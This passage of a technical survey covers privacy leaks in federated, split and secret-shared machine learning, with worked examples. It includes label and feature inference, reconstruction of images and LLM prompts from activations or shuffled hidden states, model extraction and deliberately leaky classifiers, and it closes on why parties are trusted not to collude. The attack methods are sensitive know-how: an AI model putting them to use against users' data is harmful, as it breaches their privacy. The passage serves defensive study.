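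A total can still reveal the labels if the batch is small. Suppose a batch has two customers with shopping features (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the total is (−1.85, −0.85). The only values of $p - y$ that fit are 0.05 for the first customer and −0.95 for the second, so the second defaulted. A retailer with $d$ features gets $d$ equations from each batch, which is usually enough to find every label in a batch of $d$ customers or fewer. The parties should therefore use batches much larger than the number of features.

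Encryption doesn't guarantee the retailer's privacy either. The review *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) lists attacks on the feature party's data in logistic regression with protected messages and in SecureBoost, a method for training decision trees across parties.

The retailer may also infer labels without using gradients. Training has adjusted its lower part of the network to produce embeddings that help predict default. *VTarbel* (2025) describes an attack called model completion, in which the retailer adds its own output layer to this lower part and uses the combined model to predict labels. It can train the new layer on a few customers whose repayment history it knows. *LEA* (2026) classes a party that does this after ordinary training as semi-honest. Noise in the gradients hinders the attack only if it also stops the lower part from learning to recognise defaulters, which would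 defeat the purpose of training.

If several companies supply features, each has fewer of them, as *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) notes, so each one's lower part probably reveals less alone. A feature party can compensate by raising its own learning rate, which makes the bank's upper part rely more on its embeddings. *LADSG* (2025) counts this as an active attack, since the party no longer trains as agreed. LADSG's defence combines substitute gradients, disguised labels and a check for anomalies. Training entirely on secret shares hides both the gradients and the lower part from the retailer, but it has the drawbacks of relying on non-colluding servers.

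### Features from the finished model's predictions

After training, the bank uses the model to assess new applicants. Luo and colleagues assume that a secure protocol computes each prediction and reveals only the result to the bank. They also assume that the bank has the model's weights, including those for the retailer's features, because it has to check and explain its decisions. Their attack uses only outputs the bank is meant to receive, so proving that the protocol's messages leak nothing else does not rule it out.

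Suppose the model is a logistic regression with three classes: pays on time, pays late and defaults. Softmax turns the three class scores into probabilities. The retailer contributes two features, monthly spending in hundreds of euros ($x_1$) and returned parcels per month ($x_2$). For one applicant, the bank puts its own features into the model and gets

$$z_1 = 1.0 + 0.2x_1,\qquad z_2 = 0.5 + 0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2,\qquad z_3 = 0.3x_2.$$

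The protocol returns probabilities of 0.4657, 0.3450 and 0.1893. The bank can't recover the scores themselves, because adding the same number to all three gives the same probabilities. It can recover their differences, since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their scores:

1. $z_1 - z_2 = \ln(0.4657/0.3450) = 0.3$, so $0.1x_1 - 0.2x_2 = -0.2$.
2. $z_2 - z_3 = \ln(0.3450/0.1893) = 0.6$, so $0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2 = 0.1$.

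Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.1x_2 = 0.3$. The applicant returns three parcels a month and spends 400 euros.

With $c$ classes there are $c - 1$ such equations, so the bank can recover up to $c - 1$ unknown features exactly. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on four real datasets. On one of these, an 11-class dataset for detecting faults in electric motors, they recovered ten of the 48 features without error. The bank's original default model has a yes-or-no output, which gives only one equation, so the bank could not recover the retailer's two features exactly, though it could if the retailer held only one.

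The threshold also depends on who colludes. If a phone company contributes three more features to the three-class model, the bank has two equations and five unknowns. If the phone company then gives the bank its three values, only the retailer's two are unknown, and the bank can solve for them again. Luo and colleagues assume the bank can collude with every feature party except the target.

Decision trees leak information differently. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above some amount, until it reaches a class. In Luo and colleagues' example, a bank that knows a customer's age and income can rule out three of a tree's five paths. The predicted class rules out one more, and the remaining path shows that the customer's deposits at another company exceed 5,000.

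### More unknown features than equations

If the retailer has more features than there are equations, the bank can choose the solution with the smallest values, which in tests was often much better than guessing. For more complicated models, Luo and colleagues train a generator, a small network that learns from many predictions to guess the missing features.

1. The generator receives an applicant's known features and some random numbers, and guesses the retailer's features.
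2. The bank runs the known and guessed features through its copy of the model.
3. It compares the result with the real prediction and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.

The bank repeats this over weeks or months of ordinary predictions. The generator learns how the retailer's features tend to vary with the bank's, for instance that people with higher incomes hold larger deposits, so it recovers the retailer's features more accurately when they correlate with the bank's data.

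On a bank marketing dataset with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and 40% of them hidden, the generator's mean squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guessing. Always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.16 to 0.18, so the attack's advantage is smaller than it looks next to random guessing. The attack did better against neural networks than against logistic regression, and improved with more predictions.

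Rounding the probabilities coarsely stops the exact attack but not the generator. In the example above, rounding to one decimal place produces 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bank's equations give the applicant's monthly spending as minus 200 euros. With three decimal places, the answer is still almost exactly right. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern on real data, and the generator did about as well with rounded predictions as with exact ones. Dropout, a training technique that reduces memorisation, weakened the generator only slightly.

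*PRIVEE* (2025) proposes adding random noise to the probabilities before the bank sees them. If the bank repeatedly asks about the same person and gets fresh noise each time, it can average the noise away. The reconstruction error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries. Stronger noise raised the error at first but did not stop it from falling as queries increased. A system with this defence would need to limit repeated queries or return the same noisy answer each time.

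Differential privacy fits badly here because the sensitive data is one person's record. Luo and colleagues argue that a strict guarantee would make the model useless, since its prediction would have to be almost the same whatever the record contained. They suggest that, before they start, the parties compare the number of classes with the number of features each contributes, and remove features that correlate closely with the other side's. Hiding the model's weights from the bank also blocks these attacks, but the bank could not then check whether its credit decisions make sense.

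### Rebuilding inputs from activations

In an ordinary vertical system, the bank also sees the retailer's embeddings during training and whenever it asks for a prediction. If the bank knows the retailer's lower part of the model, it can search for features that produce the same embedding. Otherwise, it can train a network to turn embeddings back into features. The same problem arises in split learning, where a client sends a server its activations at the cut layer.

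Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, attack the client's images with a server that follows the protocol. The method, SDAR, needs a public collection of images similar to the client's. For each batch, the server trains its upper part as agreed and then does some work on the side:

1. It trains its own imitation of the client's layers on the public images, so that the imitation works well with the real upper part. It does not change the upper part while doing this.
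2. It trains a decoder to turn the imitation's activations back into images.
3. It feeds the client's real activations to the decoder.

This basic version failed on deeper cuts because the imitation overfit the public images and its activations didn't resemble the client's. Zhu and colleagues therefore added two networks, one trained to distinguish the client's activations from the imitation's and the other to distinguish real images from the decoder's output. Training the imitation and the decoder to fool these networks brings the activations closer to the client's and makes the images more realistic.

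They tested it on a 20-layer network and small colour photographs. The figures are mean squared errors for pixel values between 0 and 1. PCAT is an earlier passive attack.

| Layers held by the client | SDAR | SDAR without knowing the client's architecture | PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 | 0.0237 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 | 0.0337 |
| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 | 0.0382 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 | 0.0568 |

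At an error of 0.0212, pixels are typically off by about 15% of the full range, but the pictures were still recognisable. Giving the client more layers makes the attack harder but also means the client does more of the computing. Even when the server held only the last 650 weights, the attack was still improving at the end of training. Doubling the number of filters in each layer made reconstruction easier, because the client then sends more numbers per image.

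The server needs few public images. When it had a twentieth as many images as the client, the error at the deepest cut in the table rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297. On a dataset with 100 classes, the attack still produced recognisable pictures when the public images lacked ten of the classes. But the test images came from the same datasets as the private ones, and a server might find it much harder to collect scans that match a particular hospital's.

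The U-shaped variant, in which the client keeps its labels and last layers, didn't prevent the attack. The server built an imitation of the last layers too, and inferred about 98% of the labels for photographs in ten classes. Zhu and colleagues argue that this was possible because the server's middle layers had been trained on the client's data and their weights contained enough information.

### Servers that train the client dishonestly

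A malicious server can recover the client's data more easily. It can ignore the agreed task and send gradients that train the client's layers to imitate an encoder for which the server already has a decoder. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) introduced this attack and argues that preventing it requires redesigning the protocol, because the server always influences what the client's layers learn. Clients may notice the attack, though, because the model fails to learn its task properly.

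SDAR's images were only slightly worse than this attack's, and SDAR did not interfere with the real training, so a client that checks the server's gradients for tampering would find none. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also separates passive from active attacks, and most of the attacks on activations that it lists are passive.

### What it costs to protect activations

Zhu and colleagues tried several defences against SDAR. Dropout at a rate of 0.8 cut training accuracy from 96% to 40% but barely affected the attack. Penalising activations that correlate with the input worked better. At one setting, it nearly doubled the attack's error, from 0.0220 to 0.0414, while training accuracy fell by only two percentage points. They still reject this defence, because the server could recover recognisable pictures even at a stronger setting that cut accuracy to 75%. Computing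 on encrypted activations would stop the attack but is too slow for deep networks. *Split Happens*, the design that passes the middle of a U-shaped network to two servers as shares, hides the activations from each server if the two don't collude.

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) reduces what the client sends. The client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 512, 256 or 128, and the server expands them again, so whatever the matrix discards never leaves the client. Against SDAR, the structural similarity between real and recovered images, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.83 to 0.52 with 512 numbers, 0.46 with 256 and 0.35 with 128. The defence reduced the model's accuracy by 3 to 6% on photographs with ten classes and by 5 to 14% with a hundred. It also cut network traffic from 153 gigabytes to about 5 at the strongest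 setting.

An optional penalty makes activations of the same class more alike, so the server sees something closer to a typical member of the class. At one setting, the penalty reduced accuracy by nearly half when each client kept its own first layers, but by much less when clients shared them. Sharing those layers requires clients to exchange updates, which exposes them to the attacks on horizontal learning.

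One of the three attacks in the test returned black images, with identical errors at every compression level. This suggests the attack had stopped working altogether, so the result is weak evidence of how much information the defence removed. Cihangiroglu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and their defence doesn't cover label leakage or malicious servers.

### Split language models

To adapt a large language model to its own documents without running the whole model, a company usually runs the first and last few layers while a provider runs the rest. The provider never sees the text, but it normally has the original model, including the layers it gave to the company. Fine-tuning changes those layers only a little. According to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the provider can therefore use its original copy to predict the company's labels accurately.

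In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) use this weakness to recover both the prompts and the model's answers. Their provider follows the protocol, colludes with nobody and attacks only while the company is using the finished model, so it sees no gradients. To recover the answers, it feeds the output of its own layers into the original last layers. To recover the prompts, it trains a small network on 50 example texts to turn activations back into words. It then adjusts both guesses until the original first layers produce the activations it received.

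Long texts make this search difficult, so the provider works through them from left to right, 50 tokens at a time.

Gu and colleagues scored the recovered text by its overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. On questions and answers about company finances, the score depended on how many layers the company kept at each end of a 28-layer model:

| Layers kept at each end | Prompts | Answers | Average |
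|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.726 | 0.842 | 0.784 |
| 6 | 0.623 | 0.828 | 0.726 |

Keeping more layers protects the prompts more than it protects the answers. The activations returned for the last layers already contain most of the information in the model's upcoming output, and the original last layers can decode them well enough.

For the same reason, defences that disturb only the company's outgoing activations or its input words did poorly. With four layers at each end, adding noise to the activations lowered the average score from 0.868 to 0.721. Replacing sensitive words instead lowered it to 0.746 and reduced the quality of the model's answers by about a third.

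Gu and colleagues' own defence, ADMI, moves the last layers away from the original model during training and limits how much the outgoing activations reveal about the prompt. It cut the average score to 0.017, while answer quality, measured against reference texts, fell from 0.56 to 0.516. On two larger models, it slowed text generation by 18% and 25% and increased total training time by 57% and 27%.

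ADMI did not protect equally well in every setting. With one of the larger models and a set of general instructions, the full attack still recovered answers with a score of 0.489. A simpler attack, which feeds the activations into the original last layers without any refinement, scored 0.757, close to its score of 0.807 with no defence. A company that relies on such a defence should therefore test it on its own model and data, and include the simplest attacks.

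## What remains visible when the whole computation is encrypted or secret-shared

Since gradients, sums, embeddings and activations all leak something, the three hospitals might decide to hide them all. They could split their 10,000 patient records into shares, as in Mohassel and Zhang's system, and have two servers train entirely on the shares. If the servers follow the protocol and don't collude, neither sees a record, an activation or a gradient.

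At least one party still receives the result, which is either the trained model or, if the weights stay secret-shared, its predictions. The servers know the number of records and features, the network architecture and the number of training steps.

### Facts that the shares don't hide

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run Transformers, the networks behind language models, on encrypted or shared data. Fifty-five assume semi-honest parties, and 49 protect both the user's input and the provider's model. Protecting the model usually means hiding only its weights, so its architecture and dimensions stay visible. The length of the user's text is visible too, and batch sizes and the volume of network traffic can also leak. Some systems' papers include such leaks in their security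 proofs, some explicitly exclude them, and others never mention them.

These facts are often harmless, but if hospital C submits only its patients with one rare disease, the servers learn from the number of rows how many such patients it has. If training stops when the error stops falling, the number of steps also depends on the data. The hospitals can add dummy rows and fix the number of steps in advance, which takes extra computation. Otherwise, a security proof has to give these numbers to the simulator, and the proof then guarantees nothing about what the numbers reveal.

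### Protecting inputs and protecting outputs

A simulation proof doesn't cover what the permitted output reveals, and many designers of secure protocols leave that question out.

In Pencil, the system in which a bank trains a model with phone companies, a phone company sees the model's predictions for its own records during training. Liu and colleagues state that they don't consider attacks based only on these predictions, and note that several earlier systems made the same exclusion. It is reasonable to treat such attacks separately, because no protocol can hide what its permitted output implies. But the exclusion leaves open whether a phone company could work out the bank's model from the predictions, even though hiding the model from phone companies is one of Pencil's stated aims.

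### Rebuilding a model from its predictions

For a simple model the answer is yes. Suppose the two servers keep the hospitals' model in shares and answer questions from hospital A. The model is a logistic regression with two features, age in decades above the average and a laboratory value. A asks about three invented patients and takes the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which undoes the last step of the model:

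| Age | Laboratory value | Predicted probability $p$ | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |

The first answer gives the bias, −2. The second is higher by 0.5, which is the weight for age, and the third is higher by 1, which is the weight for the laboratory value. A has learned the whole model from three questions, and a model with $d$ features takes $d+1$. Here A knows the features and solves for the weights, whereas the bank in the previous section knew the weights and solved for a retailer's features.

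A phone company in Pencil could solve for a linear model's weights using the outputs from a single batch, if the batch had more records than the model has features. Deep networks don't reduce to such simple equations, but anyone who can query one enough times can train an imitation on its answers.

Returning only "yes" or "no" slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. A can search for pairs of almost identical invented patients who get different answers. Each pair marks a point on the boundary between the two answers, and enough points determine the weights up to a common factor.

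A never breaks the protocol, since every answer is a permitted output. The servers can limit how many queries they answer or reject those about patients who don't exist, but only if the hospitals have agreed to this. The ideal functionality should therefore specify how many predictions each party may request and what a prediction contains.

### Was this person in the data?

A released result can also show whose records went into it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) measures this for several objects that a joint study might release. The study looks for patterns of gene activity that vary together across many types of immune cell. Each site summarises its patients by the ten directions in which they differ most. A coordinator merges these into ten common directions, and a patient's scores are their positions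 along those.

An attacker who has someone's gene profile measures how far it lies from the released directions, because directions fitted to a group of people pass closer to their profiles than to other people's. Suppose a site has one patient, at the point (3, 4), and releases the single direction that best fits the data. That direction passes through the patient's point but is 1.4 away from another person's point, (4, 3).

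Faes and colleagues ran the attack on data from 261 people, 162 of them with lupus. An AUC of 0.5 would mean guessing.

| What the attacker sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each patient's scores | 1.000 |
| Each site's own directions | 0.906 |
| The merged directions only | 0.609 |

Hiding the sites' separate contributions makes a large difference, especially for small sites. The AUC for a single site's directions was 0.61 with 130 patients per site and 0.98 with 20. A site with ten patients or fewer would have no protection if its directions were visible, because ten directions can fit ten records exactly. One of the three real collection sites in the paper's COVID-19 data contributed only 11 people.

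The 0.609 comes from one standard attack on the agreed result, so running the entire analysis on secret shares would not lower it. A better attack might infer more. Differential privacy would limit what any attack could infer, but Faes and colleagues found that with a few hundred patients the necessary noise destroyed the result.

They also predicted people's ancestry (AUC 0.81) and sex (AUC 0.65) from their scores on the merged directions. This is less alarming than the membership result, because computing the scores requires the person's gene profile, and anyone who has the profile could probably infer both without the merged directions.

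### An output trained to carry a secret

The output leaks described so far were accidental, but *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) showed that a company can deliberately train a model to leak information through its output. The user runs the company's classifier on a private photograph, either on their own device or under encryption, and the company sees only the score. The company therefore seems to learn only what the classifier is meant to detect, such as whether the person is smiling.

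In the simplest version, the company trains one classifier for smiling and another for a hidden trait, and releases 0.8 times the first answer plus 0.2 times the second:

| Smiling | Hidden trait | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

Rounding the score always gives the correct answer about smiling, and the company can read the hidden trait from the exact value. A real classifier's scores vary continuously, so a score of 0.2 would not arouse suspicion.

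The model needs some spare capacity to do this. Malekzadeh and colleagues built an example with two unrelated traits in which a linear classifier's accuracies on the two always add up to 150%, so if it is always right about the first trait, it can only guess the second. A combination of two linear classifiers gets both right every time.

Deep networks have enough spare capacity to encode a hidden trait in their outputs while doing their official task. In tests on face photographs, most classifiers trained to be curious in this way were nearly as accurate at the official task as ordinary ones, and their outputs predicted the hidden trait well. The outputs of ordinary classifiers revealed little about it. In one experiment, a curious smile detector's score revealed whether the person was white. A new model trained on a curious model's outputs also learns to leak the trait.

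Users who inspect the whole model may still not notice that its scores reveal a hidden trait. Curious classifiers tend to give less decisive scores than ordinary ones, but the company can train this difference away by giving up a little accuracy on the hidden trait. A more dependable defence is to round the score inside the secure computation and release only "yes" or "no", which in the example above removes the hidden trait from the output completely. The company would then lose the probabilities, which it may want for combining several models' answers or monitoring its service.

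The company follows the protocol exactly whenever somebody uses the model. Whether it counts as honest-but-curious depends on whether the parties also agreed on how to train the model. When three hospitals train together on shares with an agreed loss, no single hospital has the chance to add a hidden goal.

### Showing shuffled values to save time

Running a large language model entirely on encrypted or secret-shared data is very slow. *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, reports that Puma, one of the faster systems, takes about 55 minutes to process 128 tokens with a model of seven billion weights. Das and colleagues found that the largest model to run with conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours per token.

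Non-linear functions account for most of the overhead, so some designs let one party compute them on shuffled plaintext hidden states, which are lists of activations, one for each token. In STIP, the model's developer gives the user a secret shuffle and gives a server a model whose weights are shuffled to match. The user sends shuffled data, and the server computes on it without knowing the original order. *CENTAUR* (2024) secret-shares more of the computation but still shows one party shuffled hidden states at the non-linear steps. It argues that the shuffle is hard to break because a list of 768 numbers has so many possible orders, and reports that two attempts to break it failed.

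Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, read the text without cracking the shuffle. Shuffling a list changes the order of its numbers but not the numbers themselves. Suppose the first word of a prompt is "chest", its hidden state is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), and the server sees (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). The server can proceed as follows:

1. It runs every token in the vocabulary through its own copy of the model and sorts each resulting list from smallest to largest.
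2. It sorts the list it received, which gives (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8), and finds that this matches "chest".
3. It runs "chest" followed by every possible second token, and looks for the one that matches the next list.
4. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

As in the DAGER attack on gradients, the server can recover the prompt one token at a time, because later tokens don't affect earlier hidden states in most language models. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, this takes at most 12.8 million trials, compared with about $10^{270}$ possible prompts. Using a language model to suggest likely next words cuts the search to about 100 candidates per token, and the attack takes around two minutes.

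Some designs also shuffle the order of the tokens. This doesn't help, because exactly one list depends on a single token. The server compares its candidates with all the lists until it finds that one, then looks for the list that depends on two tokens. Rounding varies slightly from one run to the next, so the server accepts a close match.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) reports that, with both kinds of shuffling at once, the attack perfectly recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of prompts from Gemma 2, depending on the layer, and between 97.6% and 98.9% from Llama 3.1. The test used 1,000 prompts per setting, cut to at most 50 tokens. Smaller trials with more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

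The attacker needs the model's weights. In STIP and Centaur, the server has them in shuffled form, except for the embedding table, which maps tokens to vectors. Many models reuse that table in their last layer, which the server has. If a model doesn't, the server could build its own table by observing many requests.

STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem that a shuffled list has, on average, no stronger statistical link to the input than a single random weighted sum of its numbers. But a single number can be enough to identify one token out of 256,000. These designs also assume that nobody tells the server the secret shuffle, though the attack does not need it.

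The risk also depends on who sees the shuffled values. *PermLLM* (2024), the third design that Thomas and colleagues attacked, sends them to the user, who already knows the prompt. Thomas and colleagues instead assume that the parties running the model can see them. If only the user sees them, the attack reveals no secret text, and the remaining risk is to the provider's weights.

### Why the number of possible shuffles doesn't matter

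*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, a system that adds further secrets to the shuffle. A language model stores some numbers for every token it has read to avoid repeating work, and companies keep these caches in shared storage. KV-Cloak, a defence for these caches, mixes each block of a cache with secret matrices, adds a marker to one row and shuffles the rows. It uses a new shuffle for every block but keeps the other secrets for many requests.

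The attacker runs the storage and also sends the service its own request, which is one word repeated many times. All the rows in a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. A block of 16 rows has about 21 trillion possible orders, but the attacker sees only 16 different results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated word and exposes the secrets that stay the same. The attacker can then remove these secrets from other people's blocks and look up each row in a table made from the public model.

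On 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in each block, but not their order. A language model then ordered the tokens well enough to recover much of the meaning. In 100 invented cases, the recovered tokens were enough to pick the right password, card number or similar secret from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability. Changing the reused secrets between requests stops the attacker from applying what it learned from its own request to anyone else's.

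The storage operator follows every rule here, but it also acts as a customer. Under the security definition, the server is therefore colluding with one user, and a guarantee that covers only the server acting alone does not apply.

### Splitting the text among several machines

Cascade, the fix Thomas and colleagues propose, leaves the numbers unchanged but gives each machine only some of the tokens. All the machines know the model's weights and follow the protocol. Most steps in a language model treat each token separately, so each machine can do them for its own tokens. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, needs additional machines that each receive a few rows from two of the others.

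If a machine has the hidden states of tokens 2 and 7 but none in between, it has to guess five tokens at once to find a match for token 7. With a vocabulary of 256,000 there are about $10^{27}$ combinations. At a billion trials a second, checking them all would take more than 30 billion years.

Cascade took 0.74 seconds to run a small language model on 128 tokens split eight ways across 18 machines. Puma took 34 seconds, and the unprotected model took 0.09 seconds. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that Cascade is provably secure. They tested whether a trained network could fill in the missing words. With the tokens split eight ways in runs of eight consecutive tokens, the network's reconstructions scored 0.22 out of 1.

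This score describes the whole text, and each machine can still read its own tokens at the first layer. A run of eight consecutive tokens is long enough to contain a patient's name and diagnosis. Shorter runs would separate the two, but they make the gaps easier to fill in, and the score for single tokens is 0.47. Cascade also depends on the machines not colluding, because the original attack would work again if they pooled all their rows.

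### Two questions to ask about any design

A reader can check such designs by listing every value that a party sees in readable form. If the ideal functionality does not give the party that value, and the party could not have computed it from its own input and permitted output, the value is a leak that no simulation proof can cover.

Suppose the hospitals' two servers want to see the average loss after each pass through the data to decide when to stop training. They have no patient records, so they couldn't compute these losses from the final model. The hospitals can let the servers see the losses, but they must add them to the functionality and work out what someone could infer from them. Adding STIP's shuffled hidden states to the functionality would in effect add the user's text.

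Asking these questions also reveals smaller gaps. In the gene study, the coordinator is supposed to learn only the ten merged directions, but adding the sites' summaries directly would not produce them. The coordinator could instead receive the sum of a much larger matrix from each site and compute the directions from that. This sum would reveal more than the directions, since it can't be computed from them. The figure of 0.609 applies only to the directions. Faes and colleagues simulated secure aggregation without building it, so they didn't have to settle whether the coordinator would see the sum or only the directions.

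If a functionality reveals several values, the parties have to consider them together. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a test of attacks on split language models, a server that saw only the activations recovered 94.2% of the tokens and reconstructed 13.7% of the documents without error. When the server also saw the returned gradients, token recovery rose only to 97.4%, but the share of documents reconstructed without error rose to 37.8%.

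## Reasons given for trusting parties not to collude

Splitting data among several servers protects it only as long as their operators do not combine their records. Security proofs assume that they do not, so the reasons for believing it must come from who the operators are, what they stand to lose, and which laws apply to them.

Some papers assume that parties won't collude without giving a reason. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) places a "shuffler" between the participants and the server, which mixes entries of different participants' updates so that the server can't tell which participant each entry came from. In the paper's tests, this cut the accuracy of an attack on participants' data distributions from 0.78 to 0.33. The paper treats the shuffler as trusted and non-colluding but doesn't explain who would run it. If the shuffler colludes with the server, each participant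 is protected only by the noise it added itself.

Parties' views can end up combined because the parties agree to pool them, have the same owner, are compelled by a government, or are both broken into by the same thief. Most of the reasons given in the literature for trusting parties not to collude rule out only one or two of these causes. The example of the three hospitals can again be used to test these reasons, with the hospitals' records split between a server at the research institute and one at a hosting company.

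### Reputation and regulation

In *SEDML* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021), several data owners label public examples with their own private models. Two cloud servers count these votes using secret shares, and another party trains a new model on the winning labels. Gao and colleagues argue that the servers are unlikely to pool their shares because cloud providers are well-established businesses with little incentive to risk their reputations.

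Collusion harms a company's reputation only if somebody finds out. Suppose the hosting company would lose €50 million in business if the hospitals learned that it had shared its files, but the chance of discovery is one in a thousand. The expected loss is €50,000, which is less than 10,000 patient records might be worth to a buyer. Concern for reputation also doesn't stop a burglar or a court order, and an employee who copies the files risks the company's reputation more than their own.

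Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, assume that all but one of the participants may collude but that the server does not. Their reason is that large institutions typically run such servers under heavy regulation, whereas participants may be anonymous individuals. This makes sense when the participants are phone users, but hospitals are at least as closely regulated as a research institute, so it gives them no reason to trust a research institute running the server more than they trust one another.

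Yıldırım and colleagues also work out what happens if the server colludes, which few papers do. Their participants train on an encrypted model that they can decrypt only if all of them cooperate. To check its quality from time to time, they jointly decrypt a copy to which the server has added random noise. A colluding server can tell its accomplices what noise it added. They can then subtract it and use their own updates to recover the remaining participant's update exactly.

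In the final version, everyone in the training group adds noise at every check, whether or not they took part in the round. If only the round's participants added noise, then whenever the honest participant sat out, the others could remove all the noise and look for traces of its earlier updates.

The repair makes the protection much weaker. Suppose 100 participants hold equal amounts of data, ten of them train in each round, and the noise has a variance of 1 in the paper's units. If all the other participants collude, the noise left on the honest participant's update has the following variance:

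| Who adds the noise | Server doesn't collude | Server colludes |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant, to its own update, without encryption | 1 | 1 |
| The server, to the encrypted model | 10 | 0 |
| Every participant, to the encrypted model | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The honest participant's update makes up a tenth of the average, so isolating it multiplies the noise variance by 100. If the server adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to the average, that variance becomes 10. If all 100 participants add the noise instead, each contributes a variance of 0.001. Only the honest participant's noise remains, and its variance becomes 0.1.

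Encryption still has the advantage that the colluders see something only when the group checks the model, instead of in every round the honest participant joins. But at each release, this design protects that participant ten times better than the simple one if the server doesn't collude, and ten times worse if it does. Yıldırım and colleagues' main results assume that it doesn't. In one experiment, with noise added only to the final model, they estimated ε at 4.32, against 7.26 for the simple design, and the encrypted version had less than half the test loss.

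### Competitors and contracts

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how ten drug companies worked together in MELLODDY, a European research project, to train models that predict the effects of chemical compounds. The companies had a strong commercial reason to keep their data from one another. The data covered about 20 million compounds, and most of it was unpatented, so they treated it as a trade secret. Each company kept the top layer of its network private and shared only the gradients of the lower layers.

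Owkin, an AI company, ran the server that combined the gradients. Kubermatic, a software company, ran the account that handled version control and encryption keys. The project's risk analysis found that someone who saw a single company's update could tell whether a given compound was in its data more than 90% of the time. The companies therefore used secure aggregation, with two changes to the standard protocol:

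- All ten added one more mask that Owkin didn't know, so Owkin could combine the updates without being able to read even the sum.
- They left out the repair for participants who drop out, which meant that everyone had to stay connected.

The companies could read the sum, so any of them could discover that a competitor had used a certain compound, but not which competitor. This anonymity would fail if a company left the project, since the others could compare the sums before and after, and no mask prevents that. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest legal measures, such as letting companies join or leave only in groups.

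Competition kept the companies from sharing their files with each other, but nine of them could still have colluded against the tenth by subtracting their own updates from the sum to obtain its update. They wouldn't have had to trust each other with their individual updates, because they could have computed their total with secure aggregation and subtracted that. So the tenth company's protection against a large coalition depended on whatever agreements the others had signed.

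The argument from competition also didn't apply to Amazon, whose cloud hosted the two central accounts and a separate account for each company. An external auditor, Cirosec, examined the platform, the companies' own security experts went over the findings and the code, and at least three companies had to review every later change. These reviews are unusually good evidence that the software did what it should. They were also part of the argument for treating the parties as honest-but-curious, as was the point that a company sabotaging the training would damage its own model more than the others'.

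MELLODDY ran for three years, with one round of training a year, and ended in 2022. Computing in the final year cost about $1.2 million. The joint models were typically 4% better than a company's own at classifying compounds as active or inactive.

### Two operators chosen to be different

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, adds up answers from many devices. Each device splits its answer into shares for two or more servers, which add up their shares and reveal only the total. Since no server can see an answer, a device could enter a million where the question allows only 0 or 1. Each device therefore also sends a proof that its answer is in the permitted range, and the servers check the proof together without learning the answer.

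Prio's best-known use came during the COVID pandemic. Apple and Google had built a system that let phones warn people who had been near an infected person, and American health authorities wanted statistics on how it was working. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, ran one server, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, ran the other. The health authorities received the totals.

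The two operators had different owners, staff and funding, and neither had an obvious use for one person's answers. This is a better reason for trust than reputation, because it means they had little to gain from colluding. It gave less protection against their being compelled to collude, since one operator was part of the US government and the other was subject to American courts. The analytics ended with the American warning apps, most of which closed in 2023 when the public health emergency ended.

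Prio's successor, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, is a proposed internet standard, still in draft. Engineers from Divvi Up (a service of ISRG), Cloudflare and Mozilla began work on it in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The current draft is version 20, from October 2026 (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*). The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had planned to submit it for approval in December 2023. The group has since reached consensus, but the draft needs another revision before submission.

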